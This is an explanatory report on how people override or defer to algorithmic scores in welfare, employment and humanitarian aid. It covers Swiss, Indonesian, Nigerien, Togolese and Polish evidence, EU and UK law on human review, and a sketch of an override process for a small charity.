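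An audit of overrides would have missed this because the software made no recommendations for caseworkers to reject, and they made their formal decisions much as before. The policy went wrong because of how they spent their time.

Those who got the extra attention seem to have benefited. Showing a short prediction raised the share who found work within three months by about 7 percentage points. The extra meetings can't fully explain this rise, because the increase in meetings was smaller. Caseworkers may have made other efforts that the records don't capture, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The effect after 12 months isn't statistically significant.

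Leaving unemployment faster can mean taking a worse job, especially as people with short predictions also seemed to lower the wage they would accept, though data on that wage exist for only 37% of the sample. Arni and Körtner found no clear change in earnings over the following two years or in whether people became unemployed again. Across all jobseekers, the earnings result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 100 francs a month to a gain of about 250. They did not measure whether the jobs suited people's skills, or what jobseekers thought of the way caseworkers divided their time.

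The predictions were also poor at identifying who had "good prospects". They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3%. When caseworkers didn't see the predictions, people predicted to have short spells of unemployment found work within three months no more often than those predicted to have medium ones. The experiment therefore redirected effort according to a label that was close to random. If the tool had been accurate, the same behaviour would have directed help to people who needed it less.

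### Fear of blame or a taste for easy cases?

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were protecting themselves. Swiss job centres are assessed partly on how quickly people leave unemployment, and supervisors discuss the results with caseworkers. A caseworker whose client is still unemployed after six months can normally say it was a difficult case. That excuse is much less convincing if the file contains a prediction of 60 days of unemployment, while a prediction of 300 days gives her the excuse in advance.

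Their model makes this precise. Let p be the predicted number of days and b the number of days the caseworker expects without extra effort, after seeing the prediction. Supervisors start to blame her if the person is unemployed for longer than κ·p days, where κ is how much leeway they allow. If effort e shortens unemployment by a fraction e, the least effort that keeps her out of trouble is

e = 1 − κ·p/b

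Suppose κ is 1 and she expects the person to be unemployed for 100 days. If the prediction is 80 days, she has to cut the time by 20%, but if it is 120 days, she doesn't have to do anything extra. If she expects 200 days and the prediction is 80, she would have to cut the time by 60%, and may decide that she will be blamed whatever she does. A second version of the model accounts for this by letting luck affect how long people are unemployed, so that effort only changes the odds of missing the target. Effort then reduces those odds most when the target is strict but within reach.

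The model therefore implies that caseworkers will respond most when both they and the software expect a short spell. Adding up Arni and Körtner's estimates gives the following changes, in percentage points, in the chance of a second meeting within a month when caseworkers could see the prediction:

| Caseworker's own guess | Prediction up to 90 days | 91–180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
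| Up to 90 days | +13 | +6 | −4 |
| 91–180 days | 0 | −7 | −1 |
| Over 180 days | +6 | −2 | 0 |

The largest increase is where the model predicts it. The rest of the table fits the model less closely, and the individual figures are unreliable because the sample is split into nine groups.

When caseworkers couldn't see a prediction, they didn't give more meetings to people they themselves expected to find work soon. Arni and Körtner use this finding to argue against the rival explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases, either because these job seekers are more pleasant to work with or because a little help quickly produces a success. They reason that such a preference should also show up without the software.

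This counts against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. Caseworkers may like easy cases but not trust their own guesses enough to act on them. If so, they would become more confident when the software agrees that someone will find work soon, and arrange another meeting. The effect would then also be largest where caseworker and software agree, even if no one feared blame. The experiment didn't measure blame, and the model assumes that supervisors look at the predictions when they judge a caseworker's results.

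In a study of bail decisions, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that judges made 30–40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases when an algorithm explicitly recommended leniency. One interpretation, which Arni and Körtner share, is that following a recommendation partly protects a judge from blame if the defendant reoffends. A prediction gives a caseworker no such protection, because it indicates the likely result without recommending an action.

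More scrutiny doesn't necessarily lead to better use of a tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before.

An employment service could test the blame explanation by showing predictions to every caseworker but letting supervisors see them for only a random half of the caseworkers. If fear of blame is the cause, the extra meetings for people predicted to be unemployed only briefly should appear mainly in that half. If caseworkers just prefer easy cases, the two halves should differ little.

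## Humanitarian and cash aid: formulas, local judgment and appeals

Governments that hand out cash in poor countries rarely know what people earn, because most people work informally and have no payslips. Instead, they estimate who is poor by using a formula, asking neighbours or, more recently, analysing phone records. Large trials have compared these methods for drawing up a whole list of recipients, but they did not follow aid workers who overrode a formula for one household. The evidence on overrides in this field is therefore thin and mostly indirect.

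### Judging a household by its roof

A proxy means test predicts how much a household spends from facts that a visitor can see or easily check, such as the roof, the walls, a motorbike and the number of children. Statisticians fit the test's formula to a survey that measured some households' spending in detail. Surveyors then collect the same facts from everyone who might get help. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

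Suppose a formula predicts monthly spending per person, in dollars, as

40 + 12 (concrete roof) + 8 (brick walls) + 10 (motorbike) − 4 × (number of children)

and the programme pays every household that scores below 45. A mother of two lives in a brick house with a concrete roof. Her husband died two months ago, and she has since sold the motorbike. She scores 40 + 12 + 8 − 8 = 52 and gets nothing, although the family now lives on $30 a person. Across the road, a couple with two children have mud walls, a thatched roof and no motorbike. They score 32 and get the money, although the father has just found steady work and they spend $55 a person.

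Leaving out the mother is an error of exclusion, and paying the couple is an error of inclusion. The mother's file contains no mistakes to correct. Even if the formula deducted 5 for a widow, she would still score 47, because her house reflects what the family earned while her husband was alive. An aid worker who knows about his death has private information, much like someone who knows about the professor's broken leg.

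*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that programmes usually assign payments as if poverty predictions were exact. A household that scores 44 gets the full amount and one that scores 46 gets nothing, even though the formula can barely distinguish between them.

### A formula against a neighbourhood meeting

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government to compare three methods in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. Each chosen household got a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The government fixed the number of payments per neighbourhood in advance, and the researchers assigned the method at random:

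- Formula: surveyors recorded 49 facts about every household, and those with the lowest predicted spending got the money.
- Meeting: a facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best off, and held up cards with households' names. Residents agreed where each card belonged, and the poorest households got the money.
- Hybrid: residents ranked everyone, surveyors visited the poorest-ranked households (one and a half times as many as there were payments), and the formula chose among them.

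The researchers had measured spending in a sample of households a few weeks earlier. They counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line got nothing or a household above it got paid.

| | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints left in a box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighbourhood's head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
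| Heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

The formula was more accurate than the meetings, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level and came mostly from households near the poverty line. Among the very poorest, the meetings were about as accurate. Alatas and colleagues simulated a programme paying about $10 a month and found no significant difference in how much each method would reduce poverty.

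The formula's overall error rate was 30%, but its exclusion error, the share of poor households that got nothing, was 52%. About 35 of every 100 households in the trial were poor, and at the formula's error rates, about 18 of them got nothing. About 12 of the 65 households that weren't poor got paid. Researchers report this inclusion error either as a share of the households that weren't poor (18%) or as a share of all recipients (41%).

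To test whether local leaders would steer the money to their friends, the researchers limited a random half of the meetings to at most seven people picked by the neighbourhood's head. These meetings were no less accurate than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were also about 7 percentage points less likely to get paid when a meeting drew up the list than when the formula did. But the payment was only $3, which gave leaders little reason to cheat, and Alatas and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate a system that stays in place.

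### What the neighbours knew and what they valued

Residents knew things that the surveyors' forms missed. When the researchers asked people to rank their neighbours, the rankings correlated with actual spending even after accounting for everything in the formula. But the lists drawn up at the meetings matched spending less closely than the formula's lists did.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents mostly had a different idea of poverty from the one used in the formula. The formula's lists had a correlation of about 0.51 with residents' private rankings of one another, compared with 0.75 for lists made at meetings. The correlation with how poor people considered themselves was also higher for the meetings' lists, at about 0.45 compared with 0.34. Among households with the same spending per person, meetings placed those headed by a widow about 11 percentage points closer to the poor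 end of the ranking, an adjustment the formula did not make.

A meeting would therefore have been more likely to include the mother in the brick house, for two reasons. Her neighbours know that her spending has collapsed, so they can correct the formula's prediction. They also tend to regard a widow as poorer than a couple who spend the same, perhaps because she will find it harder to earn more. If the programme aims to reach the households that spend least, only the first reason justifies overriding the formula.

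Residents may also have lost focus during the ranking, which took 1.7 hours on average. The household whose card came up first was an estimated 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the household whose card came up last, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

### Bigger payments in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar trial with more at stake. Niger's government was paying poor households about $20 a month for two years. They randomly assigned 318 villages to one of three ways of choosing recipients: a proxy means test, another formula meant to find households at risk of hunger, or selection by residents. Villages in the last group each formed three committees of five people, which ranked the households separately, and the programme averaged the rankings.

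The proxy means test selected households that spent 15% less per person than those the committees selected. The methods did about equally well when judged by food insecurity, assets and child malnutrition. Residents were highly satisfied with every method, but they didn't share the Indonesians' enthusiasm for local selection. Among people who got nothing, those in villages that used a formula were more willing to see the same method used again.

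This time there were signs of favouritism. Committee members' own households were more likely to be selected than other households that looked equally poor, by 14 percentage points in the leaders' rankings and 20 points in those of a mixed committee of ordinary residents. The women's committee showed no significant difference. Averaging the three rankings cut the advantage to 8 points. Single committees also tended to leave out poor households that few neighbours knew, and averaging removed that problem too, so an aid agency that lets one village leader vouch for exceptions lacks both safeguards.

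The proxy means test did worst in cases like that of the mother in the brick house. For each standard deviation increase in the droughts, illnesses, deaths and other shocks that households reported, the test became 5 percentage points more likely, relative to the committees, to exclude them wrongly. *How to Target Households in Adaptive Social Protection Systems?*, a simulation with data from Niger, similarly found that proxy means tests were better at finding persistently poor households, while household economy analysis, a method common among humanitarian agencies, was better at finding those temporarily short of food. If staff keep overriding a poverty formula during a drought, the agency may be using the wrong formula.

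A few months into the programme, the payments had improved food security most among households chosen by the proxy means test, which was used to select the poorest. Targeting by need therefore did not sacrifice this early benefit, though it might mean smaller gains later or in other outcomes, such as earnings.

About 85% of households in the villages were poor, but the programme could pay only 43% of all households, so even a perfect list would have excluded about 49% of poor households.

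The Niger programme also came closest to testing overrides. After each method had produced its list, residents met to correct mistakes. They approved more than 99% of the households chosen by each method, but 39% of those chosen by the proxy means test spent too much to qualify under the programme's own cut-off. Anecdotal reports from the field suggest that people were reluctant to disagree with the lists, possibly because objecting could mean saying in front of the village that a neighbour should lose $20 a month.

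### Replacing the formula or correcting it

These trials don't show whether allowing exceptions would help an agency that keeps its formula. Suppose, with invented numbers close to Indonesia's, that the formula misclassifies 30 of 100 households and a meeting misclassifies 34. They disagree about 24 households, of which the meeting classifies 10 correctly and the formula 14. Replacing the formula with the meeting would add four errors. But suppose residents could change only the four cases they were surest of, adding two households to the aid list and removing two. If they were right about all four, errors would fall from 30 to 26.

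Combining the two methods could also produce worse results than either alone. Everyone at a meeting has to compare all the households, including the unpopular ones, but a request for an exception usually concerns one household and comes from someone who wants it approved.

Indonesia's hybrid doesn't show whether residents can improve a formula's list, because the formula determined the final selection. The hybrid was no more accurate than community meetings alone and left people less satisfied. Alatas and colleagues suggest trying the opposite order, in which the formula produces the list and residents may then add some very poor households. Residents seemed to be best at identifying these households, and if they could only add names, they wouldn't have to argue for removing a neighbour. The programme would need to set money aside for the additions.

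### Phone records in Togo

When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers in and around the capital, using occupations listed in the voter register. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped extend it to the countryside, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons (cantons are Togo's smallest administrative areas). Then they surveyed a sample of phone subscribers about their living conditions, trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use, and applied it to other subscribers in those cantons.

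The programme could afford to pay 29% of people there. The table gives the share of the poorest 29% that each method would miss:

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
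| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model clearly outperformed the geographic options the government was considering for the rural programme. But it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find, and a well-calibrated proxy means test would have done much better if Togo had had the data for one.

The rural figures also have two limitations. The researchers couldn't measure spending over the phone, so they judged who was poor with a proxy means test, which captures only about half of the variation in spending. They surveyed only phone subscribers, and people without access to a phone couldn't receive Novissi payments, so the true share of poor people left out was higher than 53%.

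When the model or phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were actually poor dropped by 10–14%, which would erase most of the gain over geographic targeting.

The phone score is hard to challenge because it depends in complicated ways on many features of a person's phone use. Anyone can look at a roof and see whether the surveyor recorded it correctly, but an aid worker who is certain that a family is destitute can't point to a wrong entry in the phone score. She has to bring her own evidence and ask the agency to set the score aside.

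Later studies suggest that phone records work best as a cheap substitute for survey data or a supplement to it. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that in Afghanistan, a model based on phone records identified ultra-poor households with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a measure of household assets. Combining phone records with survey data raised the AUC to 0.78.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone records with a proxy means test and community selection in Bangladesh. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone records were more cost-effective when a programme's budget was small relative to the number of households it had to screen. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has to screen 100,000 households, and that surveying them for a proxy means test costs $4 each while scoring their phone records costs 40 cents each.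 With a budget of $1 million, the survey would take 40% of the money and the phone scores 4%. With $20 million, the survey would take 2%, and its accuracy would probably be worth paying for. An agency that chooses the cheaper method could spend some of the savings on staff to look into mistakes.

### When the household asks for the override

In an appeal, the household asks for the override. Someone has to record who is objecting and why, check the claim, and have the authority to change the result. If the reviewer can only correct the data and run the formula again, the mother in the brick house will lose, because a second visit will confirm the roof, the walls and the score of 52. She needs a reviewer who can set the score aside on evidence of her husband's death and the lost wages. If a family's real objection is that the poverty line is too low, only the programme's managers can help.

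Some complaint systems can't change individual decisions. In the Indonesian trial, staff posted the list of recipients in public places and left comment cards and a box beside it. People could use the cards to say whether they were satisfied and whether the list had left out anyone poor or included anyone who wasn't. The cards were anonymous, so they helped the researchers measure opinion but gave nobody a way to reopen their own case.

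The trial also suggests that most people who are left out don't complain. In an average neighbourhood, the formula's error rates imply that about ten poor households got nothing, but the complaint box received only 1.7 complaints and the neighbourhood head heard 4.3. Some of those complaints may have come from the same person, or from households that weren't poor. People may also have thought $3 was too little to argue about, or agreed with the list. Indonesia's much larger national programme, which paid about $10 a month, led to protests, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in it. Officials facing protests may reopen cases, but the people who complain most forcefully are not necessarily the poorest.

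The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how well an appeal system works. Suppose a formula wrongly excludes 100 households, 10 of them appeal, and 6 win. The success rate is 60%, but 94 households still receive no aid. Households may not appeal because nobody told them about the list, they can't read the notice, or they would have to complain to the leader who helped draw up the list. In Niger, single committees tended to overlook poor households that few neighbours knew, and these households probably also have the fewest people to help them appeal.

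Households that are paid by mistake have no reason to appeal, so appeals correct few of these inclusion errors. Unless the agency has kept money in reserve, it can pay a successful appellant only by removing another household from the list.

Asking people to come forward doesn't have to favour the better off. In another Indonesian trial, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues compared a proxy means test with self-targeting, in which households apply for help. Self-targeting reached poorer people and cost less to run, according to their evaluation report, *Targeting the poor*. But applying to a programme is easier than challenging a decision officials have already made, so fewer of the poorest may be willing to appeal.

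### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak (2026) proposes in *AllotNet* that software that ranks people for humanitarian aid may queue them for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. A planner builds the queue to fit the budget, and a person makes each decision and can ask why a household ranks where it does. EU law also requires human oversight of some software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for assistance.

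The ranking model behind the queue is designed to learn from people's choices between needy households. Nowak tested it on an artificial population that gave 104 million answers based on preferences he had set in advance. The model recovered those preferences well and passed all 16 of his checks, though he describes two of them as weaker than their titles suggest. He has not yet trained it on real data, so the results don't show whether real reviewers would make better decisions with it. The public version of the paper omits the names of the model's seven criteria for comparing households, to avoid influencing future participants.

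The rule protects people near the front of the queue from a purely automatic refusal, as long as the reviewer has time to think. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. A reviewer who must clear hundreds of files a day may approve the software's order almost automatically.

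The rule may change very little for people further back in the queue. Suppose 10,000 households register, the agency can pay 2,000, and staff can review 2,500 files before the money runs out. The mother in the brick house is number 6,000. The software never rejects her, but nobody opens her file, so she gets no more than if it had. She may even be worse off, because she could appeal a refusal, but officially she is still waiting. Many real queues will end this way. Nowak cites a United Nations overview for 2026 that puts the number of people in need at 239 million and sets a target of reaching 135 million of them.

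The agency could protect her better by setting a date after which waiting counts as a refusal that she can challenge. It could also let anyone request a review, whatever their rank.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of low-ranked households, since many people will never ask for a review. Suppose they spend 2,300 reviews on the front of the queue and 200 on a random sample of the other 7,700 households. If 30 of the 200 are as poor as the households receiving cash, then about 1,150 of the 7,700 probably are too, and the agency should fix the ranking rather than wait for appeals. The agency would need to search separately for people who never got onto the register, because the sample only covers households in the queue.

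## What the law requires of human review, and why a right to override may go unused

Many laws assume that people are safer from a bad algorithm if staff can overrule it. Staff at Poland's job centres had that power from 2014 to 2019 but hardly ever used it. The Polish figures count how often staff overrode a displayed recommendation, but they don't show which overrides were right.

### Three categories of unemployed people

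Poland's labour ministry introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three categories using 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and time out of work, came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that the software gave points for the answers, compared the totals with fixed limits and recommended a category.

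The first category was for people who needed little help. People in the second could apply for the widest range of help. Those in the third had no access to the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them.

The ministry chose the limits to put 20% of people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without estimating anyone's needs or chances of work. It later changed its target to 15%, 70% and 15%. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%. The third category, which offered almost nothing, therefore held more than twice the share set in the revised target.

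Counsellors could change the category, but according to a ministry figure they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about 1 in 170. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) also reports that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a category at least once. The two figures are compatible, because there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 0.58% of 234 is an average of between one and two changes each.

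Other sources give somewhat different rates, but all are low. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics of just under 1%, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections below 4%. The figures may cover different periods.

A low override rate would be good news if the recommendations were nearly always right, but that is hard to believe of a tool designed to fill quotas. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

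### Why counsellors left the category alone

A counsellor could accept the recommendation without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it. While she did so, the screen showed a green warning that the system registered every change. The ministry could inspect these changes, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

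They also had very little time. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each of the sixteen questions on average. In Domfeh and Dancy's disaster experiment, people rejected fewer wrong predictions when they had less time, so the pace probably made errors harder to notice as well as to correct.

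But counsellors could also influence the category through the answers they entered. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take a job, and its 22 options included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third category, whatever the score.

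Suppose a counsellor thinks a woman would benefit from training but expects the software to put her in the third category. The counsellor could record that the woman is willing to move house or commute further, which counted in her favour in the scoring, and the software might then recommend the second category. The official statistics would count this as agreement with the software, so they understate how much discretion counsellors used. The woman's file would also contain an answer she may never have given.

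It was hard for jobseekers to catch such mistakes. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from them, some didn't know they had been profiled, and nobody could appeal against their category.

The later paper *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that policy and working conditions, along with these hidden workarounds, help explain why staff so rarely overrode the software. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on human oversight has paid too much attention to people's cognitive limits and too little to such conditions. The Polish case supports this argument, because counsellors had short interviews and worried about the ministry's inspections, and a course on automation bias wouldn't have changed either.

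### What the Constitutional Tribunal decided

In *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights objected that the law let job centres use personal data without proper guarantees. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled the arrangement unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, listed the data the tool could use. The government withdrew the tool in 2019.

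Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third category.

The Tribunal's ruling concerned procedure, so parliament could have met the objection by moving the list of data into a statute. That change would still have left counsellors with about four minutes per person and a warning on the screen.

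### Green's case against relying on human review

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, and 14 stress that staff keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should understand how the tool works, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree.

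Green argues that people often can't do what policies requiring human review expect of them. People with the authority to override a tool tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of how a tool reached its answer can make people trust it more even when the answer is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the tool's output. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which Green considers harder than making the original prediction.

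Green's argument is weaker when workers have information the algorithm lacks, as Allegheny County's hotline staff did when they worked around many faulty scores. He acknowledges that evidence but cites other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Neither side addresses a problem seen in Poland, that even a counsellor with excellent judgment can't correct an error if her working conditions discourage her from trying.

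Green also objects that human oversight shifts blame to frontline workers. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed careless investigators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. Polish officials could also have told a jobseeker that her counsellor had the final say, although the ministry had written the questions and set the limits.

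Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, by publishing evidence that the tool is trustworthy and that people can oversee it as proposed. The agency would gather this evidence by testing the arrangement first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision entirely to people.

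Such tests would have helped in Poland, where a trial with realistic interview times might have shown that counsellors rarely questioned the category. However, a laboratory test with invented cases leaves out what staff know about real families, so staff can do well on it and still override badly in practice, or do poorly on it and override well.

### Experiments on deference and stereotypes

People might also accept or reject advice according to their prejudices. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' employment. They saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

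| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No clear difference | Not tested |
| 904 people | No clear difference | Yes, whether from the algorithm or the expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The middle column suggests only that replacing an expert with an algorithm didn't make participants more deferential. They may have accepted bad advice too readily from both.

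Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal in the Netherlands had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm, which contributed to false accusations of fraud against parents who claimed childcare benefits. This explanation is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the participants in the earlier experiments in other ways.

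If workers do accept advice selectively, their overall correction rate can fail to show it. Suppose a tool wrongly gives low priority to 10 immigrant families and 10 native families. A worker corrects 8 of the errors about natives and 4 of those about immigrants. She has corrected 60% of the errors overall, but those affecting immigrant families were half as likely to be corrected.

### When a decision counts as automated

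The European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to charities as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone housing or cash aid could easily have such an effect. The right has exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but they come with safeguards such as the right to have a human review the case.

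An organisation can't escape the rule by having someone click "approve". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require more than a token gesture. The paper adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

According to Green, some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a warning sign. Frequent agreement is a reasonable reason to investigate, but a required number of overrides would be a poor target. If a tool is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would override only those 5. A reviewer who had to override 10 to prove her independence would override at least 5 correct recommendations.

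The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied a bank with a score for a loan applicant. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. If only the bank's decision had counted, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

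The same reasoning could apply to aid. Suppose a city calculates vulnerability scores and a charity gives its beds to the highest scorers 99 times out of 100. The city might then have duties under Article 22 even though it never assigns a bed. The charity's formal right to choose someone else would be a weak defence if its staff almost never used it. A court would still have to decide how far a judgment about credit applies to shelter beds.

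Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The involvement has to come when the decision is taken, so a later appeal to a human doesn't meet the test.

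The Act also generally makes it easier to use solely automated decisions, provided that people can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data on health and ethnicity. Many homelessness and refugee charities use such data, so they have less to gain from the change than, say, an online shop.

### Which charities the EU AI Act covers

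The EU's AI Act adds specific duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(a) of its Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw that help. As Nowak points out, a non-governmental organisation that uses such a tool on its own caseload clearly falls within this point only when it acts on behalf of a public authority.

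The boundary might run as follows for organisations in the EU:

| Use of the software | Within point 5(a)? |
|---|---|
| A charity assesses applicants for a city's social housing programme under contract | Probably |
| The same charity decides who gets grants from its own donations | Probably not |
| A resettlement agency, under a government contract, chooses towns for refugees who already qualify for support | Unclear, because the task is public but doesn't decide eligibility |
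| A food charity chooses which volunteers to notify | No |

A public grant probably doesn't bring a charity within point 5(a) if the charity sets its own criteria and decides for itself whom to help. A tool outside this point may still fall under another part of the Act, and the GDPR applies to personal data either way.

The software also has to count as AI. The Act's preamble says the definition shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur describe the Polish tool as a simple rule-based system, so the Act might not have applied to it. The same could be true of a points questionnaire for homeless people, even if much depends on the total score.

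Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

Article 26 sets duties for the "deployer", the organisation that uses the tool. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

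Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options, information and time human reviewers get, and who is liable for their decisions. The Act is clearest about the options, since a reviewer must be able to reject the output, but it sets no minimum time per case. A regulator could argue that four-minute interviews don't give staff the "necessary support", but an agency could reply that its staff had training and a button for changing the result.

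These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, and those for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027.

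## How to run and check an override process

The EU's AI Act requires reviewers to have authority, training and support, but an organisation still has to work out who decides what. An invented example is a charity with three paid coordinators and 40 volunteers. It has 25 rooms where homeless people stay for about three months, so it fills about 100 vacancies a year. Each week it chooses among new referrals, and those who don't get a room go to the city's night shelter. Software recommends a person for each room and a volunteer for each food parcel delivery. There is little research on how a service this small should divide authority, so the arrangements suggested here rest mostly on reasoning.

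### Who may change what

| Decision | Who may make it | Second person? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse an unsafe task | Anyone | No |
| Correct a fact in a file | Any coordinator, who notes the source | No |
| Send a different volunteer | Coordinator on duty | No |
| Give a room to someone the software didn't recommend | Any coordinator | Yes, before the offer |
| Change the rule behind the recommendations | Manager | Yes, the trustees |

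The right to stop a task shouldn't include the right to decide who gets the help instead. A volunteer who smells gas on a staircase while delivering a parcel should leave without asking permission. If she is wrong, the parcel arrives late and a coordinator has to arrange another delivery. But she shouldn't give the parcel to a different family, because she can't see who else needs it.

A second coordinator should check any override that changes who gets a room, because the coordinator who knows a client best has both the most private information and the most sympathy. The second coordinator should read the files of the client and of the person who would lose the room, and should not have worked with either. The charity has only three coordinators, so it may sometimes have to phone a neighbouring organisation to find someone suitable. A second check also discourages good overrides, so it makes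 sense only where a mistake is hard to undo. A monthly limit on overrides would be a poor substitute, since workers may use their last few on small gains.

If a room falls vacant at five on a Friday and the coordinator can't reach anyone else, she could offer it to the recommended person for the weekend only, which leaves Monday's decision open. She should override the recommendation on her own only if following it would be unsafe or unlawful, or if the person can't take the room. The record should show that she decided alone, even if she accepted the recommendation. Time pressure makes errors harder to notice, so hurried acceptances need review too.

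Volunteers need a phone number that someone answers during delivery rounds. Suppose a driver finds five people in a flat where the file lists two. He has one parcel for them and another for the next address. He should deliver the planned parcel, call the coordinator and promise nothing. The coordinator may know of a spare parcel, or tell him that the next family has had nothing since Tuesday. He should then write down what he saw, when, and how he knows. "The mother said her sister's family moved in on Sunday" is more useful than "overcrowded". If he fears for a child's safety, he should tell the person responsible for safeguarding at once rather than leave a comment. Someone should tell him what happened after his report, or he may not bother to report the next problem.

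### What the screen should show

For each vacancy, a coordinator needs enough information to notice a mistake and to see what an override would cost:

| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Room 9 to Ruth |
| Facts used, with dates | Sleeping outside (3 October), no income (12 June) |
| Not known | Whether she can manage stairs, whether she has any illness |
| Next in line | Karim, 2 points lower |
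| If Karim gets the room | Ruth goes to the night shelter |

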